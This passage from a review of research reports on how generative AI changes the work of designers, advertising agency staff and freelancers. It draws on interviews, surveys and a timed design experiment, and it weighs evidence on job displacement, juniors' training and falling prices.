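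Other interviews from that period add detail about tools but little about employment. For *We Are Visual Thinkers, Not Verbal Thinkers!*, Park, Eirich and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 designers at one large car company between October and December 2023. Two of the four researchers work at BMW Group. The designers had between 1 and 26 years' experience, and they used image generators mainly to look for inspiration and to quickly show colleagues their ideas. Seven said they struggled to write effective prompts, and one thought that using Midjourney was more like thinking as a developer does. Six wanted to give the software a sketch, and others complained that it answered one request at a time, while designers go back and forth between ideas. These are problems with the interface that a software company can fix.

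Uusitalo and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten designers from UX and industrial design (the design of physical products). Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami (2026) report in *AI Tool Adoption and Loyalty among Product, Industrial, and UX/UI Designers* that Uusitalo's team linked designers' attitudes toward AI to agency and control, meaning how far they could still steer the work themselves. Two years later, designers had less say in whether to use AI at all.

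### Pressure to adopt in 2025

In 2024 Takaffoli and colleagues published interviews with 24 UX practitioners. According to Park and colleagues' summary, companies lacked formal policies on AI and teams lacked consistent practices. By the time Cha and colleagues ran their workshops, from May to July 2025, many employers were pressing staff to use AI. The 15 workshop participants worked in the United States, Canada and South Korea, at startups and at medium-sized and large technology companies. They ranged from an intern with one year's experience to a designer with 25.

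Cha and colleagues asked how designers experience and negotiate the adoption of AI at work, and grouped the answers into individual, team and organisational levels. They borrow the anthropologist David Graeber's distinction between value, meaning what something is worth in money or output, and values, meaning what people think is good. A manager who calls a tool efficient may mean that it saves hours, while a designer may also ask whether the result is trustworthy and who has to repair it when it isn't. On this view, whether AI "adds value" depends on whose value is meant.

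Individual designers valued AI mainly for its speed. Participants used it to transcribe interviews, resize layouts, write documents and prepare presentations. A senior product designer with ten years' experience said it made him "10 times better". He also said that the tools needed constant checking, and that his company wanted him to generate interfaces with software whose output was "currently trash". He may have had different tasks in mind each time, so the "10 times" figure may not describe his whole job. Other participants described what Cha and colleagues call hidden labour, the repeated prompts and failed attempts that come before a usable result and that managers don't count.

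The participant who worried that automating his tasks made him look replaceable was a product designer who also managed growth. He had handed much of his working day over to AI, which transcribed his interviews, drew insights from them and wrote the requirement documents for developers. "I feel like I'm losing my core skills," he said, and he called it a gamble. The intern had a similar worry and asked which "muscles" go unused when the tools do the work. Automating his tasks saved the product designer time, but it also meant his employer might no longer need him to do them.

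In teams, AI mostly spread by word of mouth. A colleague showed a result over lunch and others tried the tool. But a senior consultant who led a team said that some members objected to AI on ethical grounds and that "we literally have to push them to use it". She also expected AI to wipe out many roles, so she may have shared some of her reluctant staff's fear.

Designers also began to do the work of colleagues in other roles. Two participants worried about content designers, who plan and write the text in an app, because language models can also write text. But they thought these colleagues were indispensable for legal wording and judgement, and one said she would rather work with a human. The product designer who feared for his own position did not know how to program, but minutes before his interview he had submitted a change to his company's code, which only needed an engineer's review.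 He predicted that product-minded people like him would easily replace junior engineers in less than a year.

Participants also said that people checked and argued less. Colleagues had handed in strategy documents with made-up links, and some boasted of work done entirely by AI. One senior designer noticed that teams accepted an AI answer because it was less political than taking a colleague's side. She missed the arguments, which she thought produced better designs. Senior participants believed that juniors were especially likely to accept AI answers because they had less experience to check them against.

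Designers had little say in their organisations' decisions about AI. Managers chose the tools, and two participants saw themselves as users of what others had chosen. Leaders spoke of productivity and savings, but their companies usually counted sign-ups and downloads, which measure uptake rather than time saved. Compliance departments also caused delays, and one researcher said that approval sometimes came in week seven of an eight-week project. Some clients banned AI outright, and a designer in healthcare had to comply with American privacy law. Startups moved faster. In larger firms, people often used tools unofficially until the tools became too useful to ignore.

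An employer that counts only downloads doesn't know how many hours it has saved. It could still cut staff because it expects to save time, but we can't tell from the designers' interviews whether their leaders were planning cuts.

Cha and colleagues found participants partly through their own contacts. Two participants named a third as the kind of manager who decided which tools to adopt, which makes the separate interviews more useful.

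### Industrial designers and loss of control

Designers of physical products also describe pressure from above. For *A survey of generative AI adoption amongst industrial design experts*, Abrahamsen and Sjödell (2026) interviewed 20 industrial designers with between 8 and more than 40 years' experience. The study is a thematic analysis of those interviews, despite the word "survey" in its title. They presented a related paper, *A ground-up perspective on gen-AI adoption from industrial design professionals*, at a conference in Johannesburg in November 2025, so the interviews may well date from that year.

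According to Abrahamsen and Sjödell, designers respond to management's demands for speed by picking up AI tools themselves, and in the rush they risk letting the software do part of their thinking, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. The main danger they identify is a loss of control over "micro-decisions", the many small choices in a design. A designer sketching a kettle, for example, decides how sharply the handle curves and where the two halves of the casing meet. An image generator produces a finished-looking kettle with those choices already made, and a designer in a hurry may not notice that there were choices to make.

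All the interviewees were experts, so this is a warning that skilled people can lose control even if they keep their jobs. In 2023, by contrast, senior designers worried mostly about juniors. The finding also gives managers a reason for caution, and Abrahamsen and Sjödell end by advising design businesses on when to adopt AI.

In Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami's survey, open from August 2025 to February 2026, 280 of 337 designers (83%) had used AI in their most recent project, and about one in six had not. The share who had used it was 74% among industrial designers and 88% among both product designers and interface designers. Most of that gap seems to come from the kind of project, because designers working on physical objects used AI much less than those working on digital ones. The survey doesn't represent all designers, since its respondents came through professional networks and 43% of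 them were in Iran.

### What designers did when researchers watched

The evidence so far comes from what designers said, but Cavallin and Spagnol (2026), in *When Designers Sweat*, also watched 16 professional designers work. Each had an hour to design a new immersion blender and deliver three pictures of it: a general view, a technical detail and a hand using it. The designers worked on their own laptops with their preferred AI tools. The researchers recorded the screens, logged keystrokes and clicks, gave the designers similar questionnaires before and after, and interviewed each for 15 to 20 minutes. Three professors with professional design experience then rated the concepts from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, such as originality, comfort and aesthetic quality. Only designers who regularly used AI and thought it relevant to design could take part, so the sample was favorable to AI.

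The division of labour differed from the one designers described in 2023, in which people did the thinking and AI did the colouring in. Fifteen of the 16 used ChatGPT to think with, mostly at the start, in exchanges of 20 to 40 seconds. Some asked for ideas, while others wanted facts or a check on an idea of their own. They made pictures later, and several designers drew these by hand or used ordinary software. The survey fits this pattern. Of the 337 designers, 248 had used AI in the early research on their latest project, but only 146 in the final delivery stage.

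Designers' average agreement that AI gives good results in less time fell from 3.88 out of 5 before the task to 3.38 after it. Their rating of whether AI made the process faster barely changed, from 3.81 to 3.88, but their satisfaction fell from 3.69 for the results they usually got with AI to 2.73 for the blender. The one-hour limit may explain much of that drop. Cavallin and Spagnol also tested the answers in five groups of questions and found no statistically significant change in any of them, so these shifts are weak evidence. Because every designer used AI, the experiment can't show whether they would have done better or worse without it.

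The recordings show more clearly where the time went. Some designers got stuck in what Cavallin and Spagnol call communication loops, repeatedly rewriting a prompt to get the picture they wanted. This happened only with image generation. Designers with at most one loop averaged 4.0 or more from the judges, and those with four or more averaged 3.1. The link is loose, since two of the four designers with no loops scored only 3.2 and 3.6. Loops often happened because the tools could not draw the same blender from different angles. One recorded prompt used Midjourney 6.1, from 2024, and Cavallin and Spagnol acknowledge that the problem may be temporary.

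Cavallin and Spagnol also compared ten designers who used AI both to generate pictures and to reflect on ideas with five who used it mainly to reflect. The judges gave the first group 1.1 points more for aesthetic quality, but the second group was more satisfied with its work (3.2 against 2.3). Cavallin and Spagnol also report that the second group followed the brief more closely, by 0.7 points. This is hard to reconcile with their own scores, in which 13 of the 16 designers got full marks for meeting the requirements.

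The designers interviewed in 2023 insisted that a person must check what AI produces. After the blender task, however, one participant admitted relying heavily on ChatGPT, seeing it as a professional voice and not questioning its answers. This is one person's account of a hurried one-hour task, but together with the made-up links in the strategy documents, it suggests that designers don't always check AI output, even though they believe they should.

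### Jobs lost and jobs feared

The two studies in which designers talked most about employment include both accounts of what had happened and expectations about what would happen.

| What designers described | Study | Had it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| AI transcribes interviews and writes documents | Cha and colleagues | Yes |
| Designers at a startup without a UX writer check text with ChatGPT | Li and colleagues | Yes, with no dismissal |
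| A designer submits code without knowing how to program | Cha and colleagues | Yes, pending an engineer's review |
| A designer loses core skills | Cha and colleagues | Yes, by his own account |
| Content designers lose their jobs | Cha and colleagues | No, a fear |
| Junior engineers lose their jobs | Cha and colleagues | No, a forecast for mid-2026 |
| Companies hire prompt writers in place of junior designers | Li and colleagues | No, a possibility raised in 2023 |

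Neither team reports that an interviewee had seen a colleague lose a job because of AI, or that anyone's pay had changed. The changes they describe as having already happened are to tasks and, in one case, skills.

This is weak evidence that no jobs had been lost, because both teams interviewed people who were still employed, and a designer in a very large company sees only a small part of the staff. If a manager decides not to advertise a post, almost no one below that manager will know.

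The 2025 study also included few of the people whose jobs worried its participants. None of the 15 was a content designer or an engineer. When AI lets a designer write interface text or submit code, the designer's job becomes more varied, and any loss falls on the specialist who used to do that work. Asking designers whether AI helps them will reveal the first effect. To learn about the second, interviewers have to talk to the content designers or ask the designers which colleagues they no longer need. At the startup in the 2023 study, the answer would have been a UX writer, although the company had never employed one.

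### Does seniority protect?

In 2023, experienced designers thought AI was a greater threat to juniors than to themselves, and people still make this claim. Dezeen, an architecture and design magazine, quotes Ji Han, a senior lecturer in design and innovation at the University of Exeter, who says that language models "sometimes reach the level of a novice designer" but remain far behind experts. He doesn't expect the gap to close as AI approaches human-level general ability, because he regards making unexpected connections and analogies as a human talent.

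Some of the limits that designers described no longer apply, so poor output is no longer a reason to feel safe from replacement. In 2023, designers had to describe pictures in words and redraw the results, but image models can now edit an existing picture and keep a character consistent across a series of images. That should also help with the blender that looked different from every angle, though a product with exact dimensions is harder to keep consistent than a character. AI-generated code failed in 2023, but by mid-2025 a non-programmer could use AI to make a code change and send it to an engineer for review.

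The blender experiment allows a rough test of whether experience still shows in the result. Cavallin and Spagnol suggest that skill with AI may predict performance better than years in design. The average of the judges' overall scores, by experience, gives a less tidy answer:

| Experience | Designers | Average score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| In design: 1–3 years | 4 | 4.1 |
| In design: 3–5 years | 7 | 3.7 |
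| In design: 5–10 years | 2 | 4.4 |
| In design: more than 10 years | 3 | 3.6 |
| With AI tools: 6–12 months | 5 | 4.0 |
| With AI tools: 1–2 years | 8 | 3.8 |
| With AI tools: more than 2 years | 3 | 3.9 |

Neither the most senior designers nor the people who had used AI longest did better than the least experienced. Much of the evidence that AI skill helps comes from one participant, who had one to three years in design and more than two with AI and got full marks on everything. With groups this small, one person can move an average by half a point. Still, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that experienced designers do better whatever tools they use. A graphic designer with at most three years' experience scored 4.6 on a kitchen appliance, after using AI to check whether the idea made physical sense, while a product designer with more than ten years scored 3.2.

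A one-hour task for an imaginary client leaves out much of what senior designers are paid for, such as persuading managers, knowing what a factory can make, and answering for products that fail. The 2023 interviewees also named such duties, and better software doesn't directly remove them. Someone still has to make sure that the legal wording in an app is right, and a company will want that person to have judgement. But if AI prepares the work so that one senior designer can approve it for two teams, the company will still need that designer's judgement as much as before but may need only half as many senior designers.

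Senior designers also face pressure to adopt AI. One of the UX researchers in the 2025 study repeated a common warning that people who don't use AI "will get replaced by those who do". This is consistent with the account of the consultant who had to push her reluctant staff, and it applies to a designer with 20 years' experience as much as to a beginner. In Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami's survey, experience had no statistically significant link with using AI, so senior designers don't seem to be avoiding it in large numbers.

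If seniority does protect designers, it protects those who learned their trade before generative AI tools existed. Naqvi, He and Kaur (2025) conducted 28 interviews for *Catalyst for Creativity or a Hollow Trend?*, separating designers who learned before the image generators of 2022 from those who learned afterwards. The senior designers in every study described here belong to the first group. Beginners take years to become experts, so interviews can't yet show how far the second group will get. Hiring figures for juniors will show sooner whether companies are still taking on enough beginners to have experts later.

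## Interviews inside advertising agencies

Agency staff can often see effects of AI that in-house designers cannot, because they sell their work to clients, hire outside photographers, voice actors and retouchers, and pass routine tasks to juniors. An art director may know, for example, that a photo shoot didn't take place, and why. The agency interviews include several concrete accounts of other people losing work, which interviewees usually mention in passing as time or money saved.

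### How agency staff share work with AI

Clarke and Joffe give the closest description of how agency staff use the tools. They interviewed 17 people working in the United States and Canada, for between 20 minutes and an hour each. Six worked in creative direction, five in art direction, and two each in strategy, account management and production. Twelve were 35 or younger.

Clarke and Joffe use ethnomethodology, an approach that goes back to the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who held that no instruction is ever complete. For example, "Make it feel younger" makes sense only to a copywriter who knows the client, the product and what the creative director rejected last week. Clarke and Joffe looked at how agency staff fill such gaps when they instruct AI. They give no counts of hours or jobs.

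They describe prompting as delegation. The worker invents a colleague for the task and gives it the qualities of a good human colleague. The art director who told ChatGPT to write as a 35-year-old pharmaceutical specialist also gave it the kind of style document he would hand to a human writer. Another interviewee, working on a physical installation, asked an image generator for "a Zaha", meaning a design in the style of the architect Zaha Hadid. She thought people without her background in 3D design would type "wavy building" and get something quite different. A consumer researcher used ChatGPT to sort customer complaints into five categories, line by line, and treated it like "a really underpaid year one management consulting analyst". For storyboard scripts she liked Claude, a rival chatbot, because it sounded less businesslike.

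All three needed expertise to choose the right imaginary colleague, which supports Clarke and Joffe's view that workers create the division of labour rather than simply receiving it from the software. But companies normally hire people for two of the three imaginary roles, the specialist writer and the first-year analyst.

When the output fails, the worker has to decide again what the AI should do. Clarke and Joffe call this repairing the boundary. An art director who designs packaging found that Photoshop's AI turned cotton flowers into "sludge". Over about a year she learned which words caused which errors, left tedious corrections such as a bad shadow or a rip to the software, and did the rest herself. A copywriter had ChatGPT make his phrases simpler or more sophisticated, but he decided which they needed. Both workers chose what to give the AI, but the quality of the software largely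 determined their choices. Image editors have improved a great deal since 2024, so the same art director would probably hand over more today.

Workers also have to answer to people outside the agency. One creative director had ChatGPT play the client's marketing executive and then the young consumer, switching between them because, he said, the two want different things. A copywriter writing a case study about a grocery chain had to keep removing details that the chain's lawyers would never approve. Another agency gave every client a written policy on AI. Some of its clients accepted AI for early concepts but not for finished work. The agency welcomed this because finished AI work would contradict its claims about the value people add. That agency's limit on automation was partly commercial and would weaken if clients changed their minds.

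Once a client is happy with a result, some agencies turn the method into a template. Clarke and Joffe call this "templatizing trust", because a template has to both save time and reassure a client who is nervous about handing over a brand. An art director told them that early AI images help reassure clients by showing them what the agency has in mind before it makes anything final. Interviewees describe the largest savings from templates, so these are the best place to look for displacement.

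### Who used to do the work

Clarke and Joffe argue that "generalized and abstract claims about augmentation vs replacement" are too crude to plan with. They say workers develop a division of labour task by task rather than getting one from the software, and that the promised efficiency appears only where somebody has adapted the tool to a particular office and client. This is a good objection to forecasts such as Altman's 95%, which they quote. Two agencies with the same subscription may use it very differently if one has a client with much stricter lawyers. Still, the question can have a clear answer in a single case, because one can ask who used to do the work for each template and whether that person still gets paid for it.

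One creative director's agency makes the audio advertisements that shoppers hear in supermarkets and pharmacies. Brands like to use the voice that makes the store's announcements, because the advertisement then sounds like a helpful suggestion. That voice usually belongs to one person. The agency had used AI to make close copies of its retail clients' store voices. The director said that producing advertisements this way was much quicker "since there's no human required". Each took two or three days instead of 14 to 21, and the agency now did half of its work with the copied voices.

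The turnaround fell by between 79% and 90%, but this is measured in calendar days, many of which may have been spent booking a studio or waiting for approval. The saving in paid hours could be much smaller. The voice actors' loss depends on how many advertisements the agency makes. If it makes as many as before, the actors record half as many, and they would be no worse off only if the faster service had doubled the agency's output. The director spoke of efficiency but gave no output figures. Clarke and Joffe also don't report whether the actors agreed to the copying of their voices or receive a fee when the agency uses the copy, and a fee could considerably change how much they lose.

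At another agency, an executive creative director was designing a brand for a consumer product, and the client didn't want to pay for monthly photo shoots. The agency made a set of starting images and packaged them with prompts and an automated routine for Adobe Firefly and Photoshop. The client's own creative staff could then produce new pictures each month from what the director called a "little recipe".

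Twelve shoots a year would have meant regular work for a photographer, and probably for assistants and a stylist. But nobody lost a job, because the client had never ordered the shoots, and without AI it might have used one day's photographs for the whole year. So the recipe prevented between zero and twelve shoots a year, and the photographers who would have been hired can't know they missed the work. The agency also gave up steady income by teaching the client to make its own monthly pictures.

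The packaging designer said she could now get more good retouching done "without extra weeks or extra people". She didn't say who the extra people had been. They may have been freelance retouchers, or colleagues who would have had other work to do.

Several interviewees described the AI as a junior. The creative director who switched between client and consumer compared ChatGPT to "a junior writer who is just brute force creating a bunch of copy". Clarke and Joffe write that he used the tool "in place of a junior copywriter/intern". This suggests that AI may have replaced junior staff, but it doesn't show that anyone lost a job. He may always have written his own first drafts, in which case the AI replaced some of his own work. An interviewer could have found out by asking who wrote those drafts two years earlier and what that person was doing now.

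Clarke and Joffe reply that people still have to fit the output to the client, check it and answer for it. Someone at the audio agency made sure that the copied voices paused and breathed in the right places, and someone at the brand agency wrote the recipe. They warn managers against "false hopes of full automation" and point out that senior staff acquired their taste by doing the work. I find this convincing against the idea that an agency could run itself. But the voice actor doesn't benefit, since the audio team does the checking, and the reply leaves open how the hours spent checking compare with the hours of recording they replace.

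Joffe works for Google, which has an interest in moving the conversation away from replacement. However, the paper quotes the most awkward remarks at length, which would be unlikely in a whitewash. Readers can rely on the quotations without accepting the framing. The paper acknowledges that it covers only the agency's side and calls for studies of more of the people involved.

### Photographers, models and crews

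A year earlier, some advertising workers had predicted the loss of photo shoots. For *How Knowledge Workers Think Generative AI Will (Not) Transform Their Industries*, Woodruff, Shelby and colleagues (2023) held three-hour workshops in July 2023 with 54 people from seven industries. Eight worked in advertising in New York. They were aged 26 to 38, and five had more than ten years' experience. After a presentation on how generative AI works, participants filled in cards describing changes they expected in the next one or two years, then discussed them.

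One participant argued that commercial photo shoots cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that if a client could type in a description instead, "they won't need 99% of roles on set", including models, photographers, make-up artists and set designers. Another expected AI to replace headshot photography in some industries. A third thought it "pretty sci-fi" to imagine AI as a complete advertising team that ran a campaign from start to finish without anyone's consent. Meta is now testing tools for advertisers that are meant to do most of the work of a campaign, though the advertiser still supplies guidance.

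Across the seven industries, Woodruff and colleagues found that most participants saw AI as a tool for menial work under human review. They expected some entry-level jobs to disappear but felt fairly safe themselves. Some people in advertising, business communications and software thought their whole industry might change. Participants knew that Google employees helped run the workshops, which may have made some of them more polite about the technology, although one still worried about film and photo crews.

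For *Generative AI in the Wild*, Sun, Jang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 people between April and July 2023, nine in the United States, eight in China and one in South Korea. Most worked in marketing, and only a few in agencies. Two were already working without a crew or a team. One of the two, a 30-year-old digital artist in China, used to rely on a team to carry out marketing campaigns. He had since set up on his own with Midjourney, ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion, an image generator that gave him closer control. Advertising pictures like his had previously needed 3D rendering and editing, which he said could be "exceedingly expensive".

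Sun and colleagues present this as a gain in creative freedom, and for the artist it was. He told clients to bring a theme and leave him room to experiment, because he would no longer work to detailed specifications. Sun and colleagues don't report what happened to his former team. He left them, so they may have found other projects. But at least one campaign artist no longer needed the people who used to do the rendering and editing.

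Another interviewee, a 25-year-old in creative advertising, made posters for a fashion company by generating the model and the background separately in Midjourney and combining them in Photoshop. He was explaining how he got round the software's faults, and he did not mention the human model, photographer or location that a fashion poster normally requires.

| Work | Who did it before | Who does it now | Did the interviewee say who did it before? |
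|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements in a store's voice | A voice actor, usually one per store | An audio team using a copied voice | Yes |
| Monthly product pictures | Photographers, if the client had ordered the shoots | The client's staff, using the agency's recipe | Only that there would have been shoots |
| Retouching | "Extra people" | One art director with Photoshop | Not exactly |
| Marketing campaigns | A team | One self-employed artist | Yes |
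| Fashion posters | Probably a model and a photographer | One person with Midjourney and Photoshop | No |

Neither research team reports speaking to anyone in the second column. The people in the third column are right that AI helped them. These cases show how agency staff can gain while the people they used to hire lose orders. But five anecdotes can't show how often this happens, and most date from 2023 or 2024, when image generators were much harder to control. The founder of a public relations agency told Sun and colleagues that he had tried about 25 prompts without getting a usable picture of one road splitting into two. In 2023, a client who got those results would still have called an illustrator.

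### What agencies do with the saved time

The effect of generative AI on agency staff depends largely on whether the hours it saves lead to fewer jobs, better work or more work. For *To ChatGPT, or not to ChatGPT*, Osadchaya, Marder and colleagues (2024) interviewed 48 people in 13 countries who worked on brand communication. They were aged 24 to 57, and some had never used ChatGPT. The paper covers only text and describes ChatGPT as it was in 2023.

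The study sorts the answers into four paradoxes, each pairing a benefit with its opposite. AI speeds up research, but people must then check for invented facts. It suggests ideas, but they are similar for everyone. It saves time on routine writing, but dealing with errors and leaks of confidential data can take longer than the time saved. Advertisers feel inferior to AI because it is faster, but superior because it needs their supervision.

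The second paradox led one copywriter to ask ChatGPT for taglines for a shoe brand and throw away any of his own that matched, because he thought a good copywriter should do better than the obvious. Another interviewee used the chatbot to replace a meeting. He said a brainstorm might once have taken ten people and still produced nothing good, whereas the chatbot gave him usable ideas in a few minutes. Skipping a one-hour meeting saves ten people a total of ten hours, about a quarter of one person's week. That time is spread too thinly for an agency to cut a post, so it is more likely to be spent on other work.

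Some of the 48 interviewees also feared for agencies as firms, because brands could use automation to do more of their advertising in-house. The photo recipe shows one way this happens. An agency could lose a client this way even if its staff kept all their skills and checked everything perfectly. Osadchaya and colleagues advise advertisers to embrace the tools, learn to write better prompts and give AI the routine tasks. That is reasonable advice for an individual or a single firm, but it barely addresses work that clients take back.

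Researchers disagree about whether AI mainly does the routine part of agency work. According to *Harmony or Discord?* (2025), the Advertising Research Foundation's summary of a journal article, senior executives reported that AI mainly did routine work while people supplied insight and emotional connection. *Exploring the Integration of Generative AI in Advertising Agencies* (Cui, Yuan and Liu, 2025), a study of text-to-image tools based on interviews and archival documents, challenges the idea that AI helps creativity by taking over repetitive work. It describes a process with four stages: readiness, co-creativity, validation and execution. According to JAR Inside the Research Podcast's *How Agencies and GenAI Actually Create Together*, the co-creative stage moves from shared inspiration to generating images and then adjusting them, and both the agency and the client take part in validation.

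If agencies use AI only for tasks like resizing banners, art directors' most valued work stays the same, but if they also use it to develop ideas, that work changes too, and an agency may want fewer people doing it. The blender experiment fits the second case better, since most of the designers used ChatGPT as a thinking aid near the start.

The most recent agency interviews support parts of both views. Antolín-Prieto and Ruiz-Lacaci (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial generativa y liderazgo en agencias de publicidad*, interviewed 12 creative directors in Spain in December 2025 and January 2026, for 60 to 80 minutes each. Eight worked for agencies in international networks, such as McCann and Ogilvy, and four for independents. The directors used AI early in a project for reference pictures, mood boards and first versions, and also to produce more versions and make presentations clearer. Nearly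 all insisted that the central idea still came from a person, though a few admitted that the software sometimes suggested an approach they hadn't considered.

By then AI had become ordinary. One director compared it to the office Wi-Fi. Another recalled that no one had announced its arrival; somebody tried it, somebody else saw, and it was suddenly part of the day. Most didn't tell clients when they had used it, so those clients couldn't insist on human work. In 2024 an art director told Clarke and Joffe that his agency discussed the use of AI with clients before starting any work. These interviews come from different countries, so the difference may not be a change over time.

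The Spanish directors lost most of the time they gained from AI to higher expectations. Clients assumed that because AI was quick, an agency could now show ten directions for a campaign instead of three. A director who used to present two carefully considered ideas was now asked for five, just in case. Several said they did more work in the same time, including more reviewing, choosing and discarding. A minority thought AI could free up time and help small teams, provided that someone set clear limits.

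If a client asks for ten creative directions instead of three, AI saves the agency time only if it cuts the work on each by more than 70%. Suppose an agency used to spend 20 hours on each direction and charged $6,000 for three, or $100 an hour. AI cuts that to eight hours, a 60% saving, but ten directions take 80 hours, compared with 60 for the original three. If the client has also heard that AI makes everything cheaper and pays only $5,400, the agency earns $67.50 an hour. Nobody has lost a job, but there is less money to pay for each hour of work.

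The interviews support the first half of this example more firmly than the second. The directors said extra versions were already being made, but on price they reported only that clients expected work done with AI to cost less. Antolín-Prieto and Ruiz-Lacaci don't say whether fees had fallen. They conclude that AI strengthens creative directors, whose judgement becomes more valuable as options multiply. This seems plausible, but all 12 interviewees were creative directors. One argued that their job would make no sense if AI could supply the idea, and that it could not. Directors therefore have a strong reason to believe that AI can't supply the idea.

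Much of what agencies do with AI has little to do with pictures or headlines. For *AI Adoption Challenges in the Advertising Agencies*, Cacho-Elizondo and Paredes Escobar surveyed agencies in Mexico in July and August 2025 and received 97 usable replies from the 300 they approached. In 55% of the agencies, most staff already used AI every day. The most common use was media operations, meaning choosing audiences and dividing budgets (59%), followed by research into consumers and culture (51%). The agencies named efficiency and saved time as the clearest benefit so far. The paper reports only preliminary survey results, which include nothing on staff numbers or fees. The team's interviews, finished in October 2025, are not yet reported but may show how the agencies used the time they saved.

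### What managers say about juniors, and what juniors say

Evidence of how AI affects beginners comes mainly from senior people. For *Resistance and Adaptation*, Poleac and Ionescu (2025) interviewed three executive creative directors, three founders and three heads of technology in nine European countries between February and December 2024. Seven of the nine said that AI was influencing entry-level positions. In one creative director's workplace, the brief went to AI first, and the creative staff then received its ideas and were told, "This is your starting point!"

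That sentence describes a change in how juniors work. Previously a junior might have filled a page with weak ideas for a senior colleague to correct. Now the software fills the page, and the junior starts from its weak ideas. The agency may employ as many juniors as before, since "influencing" doesn't mean eliminating, but they no longer get the exercise that taught them the trade. In early 2026 a Spanish creative director also worried that juniors would not learn to think from scratch. One person interviewed by Osadchaya and colleagues said that young marketers who write their own copy have to think about it, and so they learn how to get a response and how to explain what a company offers, which they wouldn't learn from "just driving the chatbot".

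These managers appear sincere and are well placed to judge what a beginner needs, but they are also the people who send the brief to the AI. In the papers' accounts, none of them described going back to the earlier order of work so that juniors could practise. An agency that gives a junior three days to do what software does in an hour pays for the training, and a rival can hire the trained copywriter later. Even a manager who regrets the loss therefore has little reason to act alone.

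Managers also talk about juniors when they discuss costs. In *Confessions of an agency founder and chief creative officer on AI’s threat*, the trade publication Digiday interviewed an anonymous agency head who had been present at a boardroom conversation about replacing junior-level jobs with AI. This is evidence that executives considered replacing juniors, but not that anybody did it. Such remarks rarely appear in academic interviews, where participants tell a researcher how they use a tool.

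Most accounts of resistance inside agencies come from the people who were trying to overcome it. A head of technology told Poleac and Ionescu that the creative department had resisted when the agency introduced AI in 2023. One member of the art team explained that they think in pictures, so describing a picture in words was harder and slower than drawing it. The agency responded by hiring someone to build tools that the team would enjoy using. The artist's objection was practical, and car designers made the same complaint about prompts in 2023.

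We hear much less from juniors directly. The youngest people Sun and colleagues interviewed talked about keeping up. A 23-year-old at a Chinese marketing agency considered himself an expert, yet said each week felt like a completely new cycle. In a conference abstract on digital agencies, Prastari reports that art directors and copywriters had begun to ask whether they were creative people or merely "AI-prompters". Clarke and Joffe interviewed seven people under 30, but the paper identifies speakers by role, not age, so readers can't compare the younger ones with the rest.

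A census of 14,241 British advertising staff suggests that juniors would give a gloomier account. The Advertising Association's *AI and Employment in Advertising* reports that the more senior people were, the less likely they were to believe AI would fully take over their jobs. Juniors were also the least likely to use generative AI regularly. *Supercharging young talent in the AI age*, from the IPA, the trade body for British agencies, dates the census to 2025 and repeats one explanation for this lower use, that much entry-level work is hands-on and doesn't suit the tools.

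The interviews suggest that agency staff who used to delegate to juniors can now delegate to software. A creative director who regularly asks ChatGPT for headlines counts as an AI user, while the junior who would have written them may notice only that fewer assignments arrive. If this happens often, AI could have a large effect on juniors' work even if they rarely use it, and a researcher who asks juniors how AI has changed their own tasks may miss that effect.

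Agencies that bill by the hour keep timesheets of who worked on which project and for how long. Without interviewing anyone, a researcher could use these to compare the hours junior copywriters spent on first drafts in 2022 with the hours they spend now. The timesheets would not cover freelance voice actors and photographers, so the researcher would need the agency's invoices or would have to ask the freelancers themselves.

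## Interviews and surveys of freelancers and artists

In the agency interviews, people mention photographers, retouchers and voice actors only to say they no longer need them. Other researchers, trade associations and journalists have interviewed or surveyed such workers directly. These workers report losses far more often than employed designers or agency staff do, partly because of how they earn their money.

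A freelancer's income is the number of orders multiplied by the average price of an order. An illustrator who sells a magazine ten pictures a year at £300 each earns £3,000 from it. If the magazine generates three of the ten with AI and gets a 10% discount on the rest, she earns £1,890 that year, or 37% less. A staff illustrator would keep her full pay, at least for a while. A freelancer also negotiates each job herself and hears the client's reasons for offering less. At an agency, the account director has that conversation, and the designer may never learn of it.

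### Thirty freelancers in Bangladesh

Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in Bangla between May and August 2025 and published the study in November 2026. He found them through his own contacts, referrals and Facebook groups. Each had completed at least three paid projects, earned more than $300 and kept an active profile on a platform such as Upwork or Fiverr. Eleven worked mainly in design and media, nine in software development, nine in marketing and writing, and one did small website and posting tasks. Twenty-five were students, and 18 supported their families fully or in part.

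A language model first labelled the 96 answers that discussed AI. Hasan then checked each one against the transcript and changed the labels of six. Agreement between the model's labels and his final ones is very high (κ = 0.98), but he points out that this only measures how little he changed. No second person labelled the answers, so the counts depend on his judgement.

Twenty-one participants used generative AI in their own work and nine did not. Thirteen of the users (62%) and three of the non-users said that it was replacing freelance work. These 16 people were talking about tasks, jobs or demand in general, and had not necessarily lost orders themselves. The difference between users and non-users could be due to chance because the groups are so small, but there is no sign in these figures that using the tools makes people more optimistic about the market.

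Users described large gains. One student who builds websites said she no longer writes 40% of her code herself. A graphic designer and video editor said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI could now make one in 15 minutes at most. The designer added that many people were losing their jobs as a result.

Eleven of the 16 who described replacement thought it was happening mainly to other people. Five of them thought AI would replace less skilled workers. "So whom will AI replace? Those who cannot do anything," said the owner of a small digital marketing agency, who used Gemini and ChatGPT every day. Three thought AI would take over basic tasks such as banners, short essays and simple logos, while people would keep doing the harder ones. The remaining three thought replacement was happening mainly in other sectors. One web developer considered AI very bad for graphic designers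 and content writers but said web work was still in high demand. The other five of the 16 included themselves among those affected and spoke of what "we" used to do.

Some of the eleven may be right about their own position, since an experienced freelancer is probably safer than a beginner. But the belief is also comforting. Hasan compares it to insurance, because if AI replaces only people who fail to keep up, a worker can stay safe by learning the tools. Ten participants said that AI had forced them to change or update their skills, and freelancers have no employer to pay for the hours this takes. Employed designers also told researchers that they worried more about juniors and content designers than about themselves.

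Hasan also compares his participants with the American workers who expected AI to take over only menial work. The Bangladeshi freelancers agreed that AI would take over menial work, but that work was part of what they sold.

### The adoption bind

Hasan calls the pattern in these interviews the adoption bind. Freelancers see that AI threatens people who are slow or unskilled, so they learn to use it. The task then takes all of them less time, and some charge less to win orders. Clients have access to the same tools, know that the task has become quick, and expect to pay less. The price of the task falls for all the freelancers, even though each made a sensible choice in learning to use AI.

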